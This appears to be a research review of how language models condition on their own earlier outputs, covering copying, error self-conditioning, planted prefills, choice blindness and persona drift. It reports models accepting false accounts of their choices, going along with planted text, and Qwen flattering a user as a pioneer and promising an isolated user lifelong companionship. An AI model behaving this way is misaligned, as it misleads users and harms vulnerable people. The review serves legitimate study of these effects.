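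In one experiment, models were given 50 outcomes of a biased coin and continued the series. Over 25 further outcomes, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reasoner, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over 100 further outcomes, models left that range more often. These models are old now, and a long series is likely to contain an occasional slip, so failure on the longer test is only weak evidence that the models were reinforcing their own output.

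In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the context. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then leveled off. The shift lowered accuracy on a benchmark of common-sense questions, where predictions based on the whole series were right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the model answered once in the normal way. Accuracy returned to 78% when the series began with five answers that the model had given separately, so that none of them depended on the others.

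A steady average does not rule out lock-in. In Pólya's urn, the expected share of each color stays constant, but the actual share settles at a different value from urn to urn. A test for self-confirming loops must therefore measure how far individual runs spread apart as well as their mean.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for a directional effect in models' reasoning. They compared the degree of belief that a model expressed at the start of its reasoning, b, with the degree at the end, and fitted a line:

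change in belief = β₁ × b + β₀

The score is the slope, β₁, which should be zero if the starting point doesn't predict the change. A score of 0.1 would mean that a model starting at 80% moves, on average, six percentage points further upward than one starting at 20%. He and colleagues found that models from several companies tended to move further in the direction they already leaned on event forecasts, contested opinions from an online forum and judgments of academic papers. On questions with known answers, higher scores went with lower accuracy. A separate model estimated the beliefs from the text, so the effect may partly reflect long arguments sounding more confident than short openings. The study tested beliefs about the outside world, not whether models become more entrenched in descriptions of themselves.

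Seeing its own output can also make a model's behavior more balanced. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), researchers asked models for random draws from a uniform distribution. Models that saw all their previous draws spread their answers fairly evenly, while models that saw only the last one were strongly biased. The full history worked like an urn that gains a ball of the opposite color after each draw, which keeps the colors in balance. Following the request meant varying the answers, whereas a single speaker in a conversation is usually expected to be consistent.

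### Copying

Most current language models use a network design called the transformer, which tends to repeat text already in its context. Its attention mechanism lets each new token depend on any earlier one. Researchers usually attribute copying to parts of this mechanism called induction heads, which match the current token to an earlier occurrence and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If "check" came after "I always" earlier in the conversation, "check" is more likely to follow the next "I always."

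In an example from *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. The repetitions gave no reason to think A was correct. A single repeated token produced a weaker version of the effect.

Researchers first studied this as a defect in writing quality, because early models often got stuck on one sentence. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that repetition raised a sentence's probability more when that probability was higher to begin with, and had less effect on strings of random tokens. Greedy decoding selects the sentences that gain most, and *Penalty Decoding* (2023) found the effect strong with greedy decoding and weaker with random sampling. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) traced the problem to repetition in the training data. A version of GPT-2 trained to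 rely less on repeated words still repeated phrases occasionally but no longer fell into endless loops.

Stock phrases such as "I've double-checked everything" are common in human writing, so they are probably among the sentences that repetition strengthens most. If the model also infers a character from the text in its context, each copy adds to the apparent evidence for that character.

### Salience: which statements count most

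Statements in a context differ in how strongly they affect what the model writes next (their salience), whereas every ball in Pólya's urn is equally likely to be drawn.

Recent statements usually count more. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) examined how often models repeated a behavior such as refusing a request. Behavior in the previous turn had by far the largest association with behavior in the current one, and behavior two or three turns back had a smaller but still positive association. This recency effect weakens lock-in because an early statement loses influence, but a model that restates its self-description every few turns keeps renewing that influence.

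Position matters too, because models copy the layout of earlier replies as well as their wording. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) noticed in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that Gemma 3 models stopped writing out their reasoning when their earlier replies contained none, even though the instructions asked for it. Similarly, if three replies end with "As always, I've verified this", the fourth has a good chance of ending that way too. A doubt in the middle of one paragraph is less likely to be repeated because it has no regular position in the replies.

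The evidence on distinctive wording is thinner. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment on models that listen and speak at the same time. Researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, and counted how often it recurred over the next 20 seconds. More insertions led to more recurrences. However, the experiment did not compare "purple" with a common word, and the words that dominated the models' spontaneous loops were ordinary ones such as "of", "you" and "okay". A distinctive phrase may still have an advantage because it may have had only one continuation earlier in the conversation. A common word such as "I" has usually had many, so copying from earlier text does not favor a single next word.

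Exact repetition encourages copying the most because every token in the phrase has an earlier match. A paraphrase has fewer matches, although it could be just as persuasive to a model that infers character from meaning. In the urn model, a claim that closes every reply in the same words adds several balls at a time, while a hedge that appears once adds only one. Differences in salience can therefore create the unequal weights that turn random lock-in into drift.

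### Errors that lead to more errors

The clearest evidence that a model's apparent past changes its later behavior comes from experiments where researchers write that past themselves. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time.

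A model with a constant 99% accuracy per step has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step also declined over long tasks. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an old mistake did not automatically produce a new one.

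Even with an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start because of the long context, though very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 largely avoided this drop. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy fell further in every model that answered without first reasoning, including the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and compare it to a drift in personality, towards one that makes errors. The effect would fit the idea that the model infers what sort of speaker it is writing, but a general tendency to continue any pattern would produce the same result.

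Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which reason at length before they answer, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, may have made these models less inclined to continue patterns they see. It may also have helped that the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns and that the models' new reasoning did not refer back to their previous answers. Gemma 3 models still showed the effect when told to think step by step, so writing out some reasoning is not enough to prevent it.

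The experiment tested arithmetic, where the model can work out the correct answer at each turn without trusting its earlier outputs. It can't calculate the answer to a question such as "Are you a careful assistant?" in the same way. To see whether the effect occurs in less artificial work, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents on three benchmarks. They judged that about 20% to 48% of the failures looked similar, depending on the benchmark, but they acknowledge that such judgments are subjective.

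### The model's mistakes and the user's

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, compared wrong answers in assistant turns with wrong answers suggested by a user. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Measure | Wrong or opposing answer in assistant turns | Same kind of answer from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in coding accuracy | 36% | 45% |
| Drop in accuracy on spatial math problems | 37% | 39% |
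| Answers that switched sides on controversial claims | 28% | 18% |

The coding figures compare five assistant turns with a single suggestion from a user, so the user's error had more effect per mention. On controversial claims, the models switched sides more often to agree with what they had apparently said before than to agree with a user. Without either prompt, they took their less usual side less than 5% of the time. The 28% figure is the most relevant here because opinions are closer to self-descriptions than code is, but it still doesn't measure what a model says about itself.

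Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned before answering in these tests, but wrong answers in the context still made it worse at the math problems. So the result for the Qwen3 thinking models does not extend to all reasoning models or all tasks. One difference is that the running-total task required a new calculation at every turn, while Nam and colleagues repeated the same question, which makes the old answer easy to reuse.

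The researchers also varied the number of repetitions, using three small open models and six sets of multiple-choice questions. One wrong assistant answer lowered performance by 10% to 42%, and five copies of it lowered performance by 24% to 62%. The copies added no information, so the larger drop is close to a direct demonstration of double counting. A common cause cannot explain the drop either, because the researchers picked the wrong answers at random from the options.

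The models mostly repeated the planted wrong answer instead of making new mistakes. On a set of hard science questions with four options, a random wrong guess would match the planted one a third of the time. When Gemma 2 2B had seen the planted answer twice, 45% of its wrong answers matched it. That share rose to 94% when it had seen the answer five times and 98% after ten. The models' answers also became less varied. Nam and colleagues measured this variety as entropy, which is 2 bits when all four options are equally likely and 0 when the model always gives the same one. After ten repetitions, entropy fell from 1.16 to 0.48 bits for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.86 to 0 for Gemma 2 9B.

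Repeating correct and harmless answers also narrowed the range of replies. When Gemini 2.5 Pro answered open-ended questions from real users 50 times each, it gave an average of 49 different replies per question. With five copies of one of its own replies in the context, the average fell to 8. GPT-4.1's average fell only from 48 to 46 on the same questions, so susceptibility varies a good deal between models.

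### How long a behavior carries over

Simhi and colleagues measured carry-over in conversations built from existing sets of questions, without planting answers turn by turn. They labeled each reply for whether it showed a certain behavior, such as refusing, making a factual error or agreeing with the user against the evidence. They then treated each conversation as a chain with two states, present and absent, in which the next state depends only on the current one.

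The main statistic is the trace, the sum of the two probabilities of staying put:

trace = P(present | present) + P(absent | absent)

If the previous turn makes no difference, the trace is 1. For example, a model that refuses 70% of requests regardless of history has a trace of 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. Averaged over three open models and six datasets, the trace was 1.31. It was lowest for factual errors, at about 1.12, and highest for refusals. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse, a refusal followed a refusal 90% of the time and compliance followed compliance 67% of the time, for a trace of 1.57.

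Subtracting 1 from the trace gives the fraction of the effect that survives each turn. In the long run, a chain with the SORRY-Bench probabilities refuses about 77% of requests. Immediately after a refusal the chance of another is 90%, an excess of 13 percentage points. The excess shrinks by a factor of 0.57 per turn, so the chance is 84% two turns after the refusal and 81% after three. The excess halves in:

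ln 2 / −ln 0.57 ≈ 1.2 turns

At the average trace of 1.31, the influence of a refusal halves in about 0.6 turns. In Pólya's urn, by contrast, the effect of the first ball never wears off. If the chain describes models correctly, one refusal has little influence after five or six turns. The true decay is probably somewhat slower because of the small associations with earlier turns.

Even the trace of 1.57 may overstate the influence of history, because Simhi and colleagues ordered the questions so that each was similar in meaning to the one before. A model would probably refuse two neighboring requests for help with fraud even in separate conversations, and that alone would push the trace above 1.

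When the researchers shuffled the questions, the average trace fell to 1.06, and the SORRY-Bench figure fell from 1.57 to 1.09. They conclude that carry-over depends on a coherent topic. But we would also expect a sharp fall if similar questions had produced most of the correlation.

The other, more informative check used one Llama model and kept the current question the same, comparing conversations in which the behavior had or had not appeared in the previous turn. For SORRY-Bench, the probability that the behavior repeats and the probability that it stays absent add up to about 1.17. Across all six datasets, the sums range from 1.03 to 1.20. Some association with history therefore remains when the question is fixed, but on SORRY-Bench it is about 0.17 instead of 0.57. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the 0.17 comes from a single model and a selected set of questions.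 If 0.17 is nearer the truth, more than 80% of the excess is gone after one turn.

Even when the current question is held constant, the previous question can vary. An alarming request may cause a refusal and also make the next request look more suspicious, so the user's words could be causing both refusals. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't strictly establish causation.

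## Whether models treat their own words differently from other people's

If a model has written "I double-check" earlier in a conversation, that sentence may influence its next reply because the model wrote it, or only because it is in the context. If only its presence in the context matters, a description typed by a user could start a self-confirming loop as easily as the model's own. Researchers have studied this by keeping a text the same and changing who it appears to come from. Most of the texts were factual answers, opinions or stated preferences rather than descriptions of the model's character.

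### Hiding a model's first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models questions with two possible answers, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. A second prompt then asked for a final answer, with the first answer either shown or replaced by "xx". This prompt also included an invented adviser, presented as another model, that agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or had its answer blanked out. Because the adviser was invented, the researchers could give it any stated accuracy from 50% to 100%. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 resulting conditions.

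Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. Most of this gap came from cases where an adviser disagreed, in which Gemma switched 39.2% of the time with its first answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden. Without advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer. It changed a hidden one about 12% of the time, as inferred from the averages, because of random sampling and small differences in the prompt.

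Seeing its first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, as measured by the probabilities it gave to the two options. This rise was unwarranted because the question was still in the context, so the earlier answer added no information that Gemma could not work out again. Gemma treated the answer as evidence when it should have treated it as an intervention.

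Copying might produce the same pattern, including the rise in confidence. To check this, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, then replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so it was not copying blindly. But the task was so easy that Gemma could have corrected the planted answer even if it had a habit of copying, and that habit may matter more when a model is unsure. In another check, the researchers put the latitudes of 400 invented cities in the context, so that the facts were as accessible as the earlier answer. Answers still changed less often when the earlier answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

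The control most relevant to ownership changed only the stated source of the first answer. When the prompt attributed it to another model of similar size, Gemma changed a visible answer in 33.2% of cases and a hidden one in 31.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. So the presence of an answer alone does not explain the original gap. Gemma's behavior was also the reverse of what the evidence justified, because only another model's answer could have contained new information.

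However, the new prompt also included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown. The original prompt had no such warning about Gemma's own answer, so Gemma may have discounted the other model's answer because of the warning, not because another model wrote it. Kumaran and colleagues do not report repeating this control on other models.

The basic effect also appears in other models. Hiding the first answer raised the rate at which models changed it by 16.7 percentage points in Gemma 3 27B, 15.3 in GPT-4o and 24.5 in o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Without advice, GPT-4o changed 0.7% of its answers when they were visible and 35.2% when they were hidden. DeepSeek 7B changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it than when the adviser disagreed, so the researchers did not analyze it further. In the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in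 2026, Kumaran and colleagues report that the bias extends from simple factual questions to reasoning tasks.

The models that clung to their own answers also overreacted to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Bayes' rule gives:

P(answer is right) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

The model should lose about 17 points of confidence and keep its answer. When Gemma could not see its first answer, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. A drop that large would leave the model about 37% confident in this case, and it would switch answers. If Gemma's initial confidence was below 77%, it usually changed its answer even when the adviser had 50% accuracy, no better than a coin toss. A model could therefore keep a self-description for a long time in a conversation where nobody questions it, then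 abandon it at the first objection.

A model's stated confidence may differ from the probabilities it assigns. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that the probabilities track the evidence for an answer and whether it is correct, while confidence stated in words is closer to a measure of how ready the model is to commit. So when a model writes "I'm certain I checked," the certainty may reflect its readiness to commit more than whether it checked.

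### Assistant turns and user turns

A model can also tell whose words it is reading from the role label on each turn. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed the same answer to a multiple-choice question in either an assistant turn or a user turn, then asked six open models how confident they were that it was correct. On average, every model was more confident when the answer was in the assistant turn. The average difference was 16 percentage points when confidence was measured by the probability of the word "true", 18 when the models stated a percentage, and 27 when they chose a phrase between "very low" and "very high". The largest difference was 11 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 42 points for Qwen3 4B.

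The researchers tried all four options for every question, so most of the answers in the assistant turn were wrong, and many were ones the models would not have chosen. Since the models had not produced these answers, their extra confidence in them must have come from the answers being in the assistant turn. Deference to users cannot explain the result, because it would have made the models more confident in the user's answers.

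Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a similar difference in how models handle mistakes. If a user's message says that 1 + 1 is 3, a model will usually correct it. If the same sentence is in the model's own turn, the model may simply stop there. Tsui measured the gap as:

blind spot = 1 − P(right final answer | error in assistant turn) / P(right final answer | error in user turn)

For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in user turns but only 28% of the same errors in assistant turns has a blind spot of 65%, because the second rate is 65% lower than the first. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot, so the models had the knowledge to correct themselves.

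Part of the gap may come from the experiment's layout. In an assistant turn, the model continues a reply that already contains the error, whereas after a user turn it starts a new one. Tsui therefore makes a claim only about conversational role, not about authorship. When mistakes that models had made and failed to correct were moved into a user turn, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This suggests a smaller effect in ordinary use, although in many of those cases the model may not have known the right answer.

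Tsui's explanation is that a model may have learned from its training dialogues that assistants do not take back what they have said. In five common sets of such dialogues, the typical example contains no word like "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction, because people rarely publish an answer that reverses itself halfway through. This explanation does not require the model to favor its own earlier words.

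Models also judge an action more leniently when it appears in their own turn, but Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that telling a model it was the author does not by itself have this effect. When Kumaran and colleagues attributed Gemma's first answer to another model, the answer stayed in the assistant turn, as far as the published prompt shows. If so, an explicit label may be able to cancel the effect of position even though it cannot create it.

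### The dispute over GPT-4o's opinions

People who write an essay against their own views often move towards the essay's position, especially if they feel they chose to write it. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, looked for the same pattern in GPT-4o. They had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. They then told it to ignore the essay and give its true view of Putin by rating him on four seven-point scales.

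The first study used 50 conversations for each type of essay. GPT-4o rated Putin 1.04 standard deviations above the average rating after a favorable essay, at the average after a control essay, and 1.03 standard deviations below it after a critical one.

Lehr and colleagues recognized that the tone of an essay could simply carry over into the text that follows it, so they ran a second study with 900 conversations. In half of them, they ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In the other half, they said that it could choose freely, but that they already had plenty of one kind and would find the other more useful. The average ratings were:

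| Essay | Ordered | Apparently chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable to Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Critical of Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between favorable and critical essays was 1.76 when GPT-4o was following orders and 2.32 when it appeared to have a choice. Better essays do not explain the increase, because adjusting for Claude 3.5's ratings of the essays' quality and positivity about Putin left the effect of choice almost unchanged. Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self.

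The reported effects were much larger than in experiments with people, but this comparison means little. The usual measure of effect size divides the change in ratings by how much ratings vary within a group, and ratings vary far less across repeated runs of one model than across a group of people with different politics.

Cummins and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reply that small details of a prompt can have large and unexpected effects even if the model has nothing like a self. They also show that a favorable or critical essay shifts GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who wrote it. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues present new data that they say invalidate this evidence. They add that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient.

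Cummins and colleagues found that an essay could change GPT-4o's ratings even when GPT-4o was not its author. The original data support this, since about three-quarters of the gap was present even when GPT-4o had no choice. But authorship may also have an effect of its own, and the finding does not explain why choice made a difference.

Lehr and colleagues' evidence shows that the wording about choice affected GPT-4o's ratings of Putin, but not that GPT-4o has a self. A person who volunteers to praise Putin probably likes him more than a person who was ordered to. A model that predicts human text would have learned this, and even if it treated its essay as a stranger's, it would predict more favorable ratings from a volunteer. We would therefore expect choice to have an effect if the model were only conditioning on the whole conversation. To separate the two explanations, researchers could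 tell the model that someone else wrote the essay, either by choice or under orders, and see whether choice made as much difference.

*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025) also reports sensitivity to choice. Agents favored their own choices more when they appeared to be in control, and this bias may be weaker in larger models.

### Cognitive dissonance and self-perception

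Psychologists have two main explanations for why people change their attitudes after acting against them. In Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957, people feel uncomfortable when their attitudes, beliefs and actions conflict, and they change one to relieve the discomfort. In Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which doesn't involve discomfort, people work out their own attitudes much as an observer would, by looking at what they have done and in what circumstances.

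Festinger's and Bem's theories often predict the same behavior. In an experiment published in 1959, participants spent a long time turning pegs on a board. The researchers then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that the task was enjoyable. Those who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received $20 did. According to Festinger's theory, $1 was too little to justify the lie, so the participants relieved their discomfort by deciding that the task hadn't been so bad. According to Bem's, they reasoned that nobody would praise a dull task for $1, so they must have enjoyed it.

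Bem's theory matches a self-confirming loop more closely. It needs only a record of behavior and an inference from that record, and a language model has the record in its context. The theory also explains why choice matters, because an order can explain the behavior without reference to the person's attitudes.

In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) simulated Festinger's and Bem's theories, along with Elliot Aronson's version of dissonance theory, which covers only threats to a person's view of themselves as moral or competent. Gemma 2 played characters with invented memories and personalities. In the Festinger version, the model listed a character's attitudes and beliefs, looked for conflicts, and stored a thought that would resolve them. In the Bem version, it inferred what kind of person the character was, what kind of situation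 this was, and what such a person would do. In a fourth version, Gemma 2 acted without these steps.

The simulated peg task paid $5 or $200 to allow for changes in prices and incomes. Characters rated their enjoyment from −5 to 5:

| Payment | People in 1959 | Festinger version | Bem version | Gemma 2 without added steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Large | −0.05 | 0.09 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
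| None | −0.45 | 0.22 | −0.46 | 0.40 |

Gemma 2 without the added steps did not give higher ratings for the small payment than for the large one. The contrast was sharper in a simulation of a 1975 experiment, where the experimenter told participants that they would have to eat a dead earthworm, then gave them the option of measuring it instead. In the original experiment, 80% ate the worm. In the simulation, 60% of the Festinger characters and 86% of the Bem characters ate it, but none of the characters that Gemma 2 played without the added steps did.

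These results cannot show which theory is right, because Matyas and colleagues adjusted the simulations until they all reproduced the known results. For example, some characters treated the pegs as a form of meditation, so the researchers gave them a memory of finding the task tedious. The simulations also don't show that models change their attitudes the way people do.

The failures of the unmodified Gemma 2 suggest that a model does not automatically revise its view of itself after acting in a certain way, even when the action is in its context. The revision appeared when the software made the model write down what kind of person it was playing and then read its answer before acting. A loop may therefore be more likely in agents whose software regularly prompts them to reflect on themselves, though this conclusion is tentative because of the amount of tuning.

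### Recognizing planted text

A model may favor text in its own turn without being able to tell whether it wrote that text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, using 1,527 harmless questions about preferences, such as whether the model would choose indie or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in seven wordings. A stated preference is a small claim about oneself, so this experiment is closer to self-description than the others are.

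The researchers planted text in the model's reasoning, at the start of its reply, or as a complete earlier reply. They then asked it whether any of the assistant's text had come from elsewhere. When the planted text argued against its usual preference, Claude Opus 4.5 noticed it in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was. It never disowned text it had written. Its success rates on planted and genuine text averaged 55% to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. With the most helpful prompting, it noticed 95% of the text planted in its reasoning. Only four of the eight models did better than chance in the main test.

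Whether a model noticed planted text had little to do with whether it resisted it. When Wang and colleagues planted an entire earlier reply, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without reporting anything wrong in 28% of cases. When they planted the opening of its current reply, it reported the text as foreign but went along with it in 28% of cases. Across all the models and conditions, the correlation between noticing and resisting was only 0.08. A model can therefore recognize that it did not write "I am reckless" and still continue as a reckless character would.

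Style helped the models detect planted text. Anthropic's models noticed planted reasoning much more often after a different model had rephrased it, but they were not consistently better at resisting it. Resistance depended more on preference than on style, since models tended to return to what they normally say. Some models also relied on clues unrelated to style. In records of programming tasks, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work, and Opus 4.5 mentioned hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in another model's messages.

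Models rarely use this ability unless asked. In a test of 14 models on 2,772 items built from existing conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 did best. Given an original turn and its replacement, it rated the replacement as more suspicious about 80% of the time. But when the models only had to continue a conversation containing a replaced turn, they almost never objected, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

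### Greater certainty after its own text

A model's predictions can also show that it recognizes its own text, even if it never reports this. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. Llama 3.1 70B read replies to the same 20 prompts from itself and four other models. Its predictions were most certain on its own replies, and placing the text in an assistant turn made them more certain still. In a repeat of the test, five models read one another's replies and each was most certain on its own, so Llama's result wasn't just because its text was easier for every model to predict.

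The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. It also depended on training. OLMo 3 32B, an open model available at several stages of its training, showed no effect as a base model. After training on example dialogues, it was more certain about its own text only in assistant turns. Training on preferences between pairs of replies extended the effect to text outside those turns, and reinforcement learning strengthened it further. Llama 3.1 70B was most certain when reading text it had written as the default Assistant, which suggests that the effect is strongest for the character that post-training reinforces most.

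G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to surprise, which is high when the model has just read a token that it considered unlikely. They fitted this relationship, in which entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next token:

change in entropy / entropy ≈ a × (surprise − entropy) / entropy + β

When a model samples from its own probabilities, its average surprise equals its entropy. The first term therefore averages zero, and any steady change must come from the constant β. When Llama read web text, β was close to zero, but it was strongly negative at the start of a reply in chat format. In a chat, the model became more certain of what to write next even when its latest token was exactly as surprising as expected. This resembles the growing confidence of a self-confirming loop, but the model became more certain about its choice of words, not about whether a claim is true.

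The researchers also asked Llama to report planted text. For instance, they asked it to think of a food and planted "Haggis is" as the start of its answer. On the five topics where it reliably detected such openings, it gave a probability of 56% to 99% that the text was planted. They then replaced its internal record of the question with the record of a question about haggis. The probability fell below 1% on four topics and to 16% on the fifth. Llama had apparently been comparing its answer with a topic it had selected while reading the question.

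This comparison did not use the internal surprise signal that affects the model's uncertainty. A model can therefore become more certain after reading its own text without using the mechanism that lets it report who wrote the text. Much of this work used Llama 3.1 70B and short prompts, so it is unclear how newer models behave in long tasks that mix their own words with search results and files.

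### False accounts of earlier choices

Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for people's failure to notice that someone has swapped the option they chose for another. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better one in each. Wu sometimes showed them the reply they had rejected and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. The participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps.

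Wu then tested fifteen models on 200 pairs of replies. After a model had chosen one reply and explained why, Wu congratulated it on preferring the other and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false account in at most 1.5% of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. The comparison with people is uneven because the models could still read both replies and their own earlier choice, whereas the human participants could see only the reply they had supposedly picked.

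DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false account in 1.5% of cases when its earlier explanation was in the context, and in 51.7% when its first reply contained only the label of its choice. The label alone was enough to show that the account was false, but DeepSeek-R1 often did not use it. Wu concludes that some models detect the swap by comparing it with their earlier text, not by monitoring themselves. DeepSeek-R1 was an extreme case. Acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models, and six still detected nearly every swap.

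Some of this acceptance may be deference to the user. When Wu described a model's choice correctly but urged it to reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. Whatever the cause, a model that accepts a false account of its choice adds a new false statement to its own turn. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 had called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive". After Wu told it that it had preferred Response A, it praised the same response as focused and clear, so the context then contained the model's own reason for a choice it had never made.

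### Recognition and the strength of a loop

In principle, a model's ability to recognize its own words should weaken a self-confirming loop. The model must know that it wrote "I double-check" before it can treat the sentence as its own act rather than as evidence that it double-checks. It could then look for a search log before relying on the claim.

So far, models have mostly committed more strongly to text marked as their own. Gemma defended its answer when the prompt called the answer its own, and the models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested trusted an answer more when it appeared in an assistant turn. Being able to spot planted text would not help much with self-confirming loops, because they consist mainly of text the model wrote itself. If Opus 4.5 had written "I always check my sources", it could correctly recognize the sentence as its own even if the sentence were false.

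None of these experiments tested whether a model describes itself differently after reading a self-description it generated than after reading an identical one from another source. The result of such a test would affect how we read the studies of planted errors by Sinha and colleagues and by Nam and colleagues. Those studies may underestimate how strongly a model's real history influences it if models give extra weight to words they recognize as their own, or overestimate it if recognition makes models more careful.

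## Where long conversations settle: persona drift and stable end states

Whether a persona holds, fades or turns into something else during a conversation depends on the relative strength of three influences. On its own, a self-confirming loop would make the persona harder to change as the conversation grew, because the context would fill up with the model's own statements about itself. Training favors the default Assistant character, and users push in directions of their own.

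### A direction for the Assistant

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. *The Assistant Axis* describes a search for a direction in these numbers that shows how closely a model is playing its default character. The study covers three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers put 240 questions to each model in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, using five system prompts per role. They threw out answers in which the model had not taken on the role and averaged the activations over the rest, which gave them one list of numbers per role. They did the same for the model in its default character. The axis is the difference:

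axis = average for the default Assistant − average over all roles

Activations that lie far along this axis resemble the Assistant's. The researchers also looked for the direction along which the roles differ most, without using the Assistant's activations, and found a similar axis in all three models. Bards and ghosts were at one end, and reviewers and consultants were at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the reviewers' end.

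Adding a multiple of the axis to a model's activations changes how it behaves. Qwen still gave its name as Qwen when told to act as a debugger, but when the researchers also pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

### Which conversations cause drift

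To see how the persona changes over time, the researchers had another AI model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns and gave the model under test no system prompt. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models drifted slightly in coding and writing help but stayed within the Assistant's normal range. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical talk about AI. All three models tested showed this pattern, regardless of which of three other models played the user.

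In one conversation, a user told Qwen that it was doing more than pattern matching. Qwen hedged at first, but by the time the user mentioned worried relatives, it was calling the user a pioneer of a new kind of mind. In another conversation, Qwen promised an increasingly isolated user that it would be with them forever. That promise comforts the user, but it is also a claim about the model, and it stays in the context, where Qwen can build on it in later replies.

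Either the user's messages or the model's own replies could drive this drift. *The Assistant Axis* tests this by converting 15,000 user messages into numbers that represent their meaning and using them to predict where the model's next reply falls on the axis. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in that position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The researchers conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position.

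The conclusion is plausible, but the test is indirect because it doesn't use the model's previous position as a predictor. A user's tenth message is partly a response to the model's ninth. If a model claims to have feelings and the user asks what they are like, the user's question will predict an emotional answer, even though the model's claim prompted the question. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to keep the user's messages fixed and rewrite the model's earlier replies.

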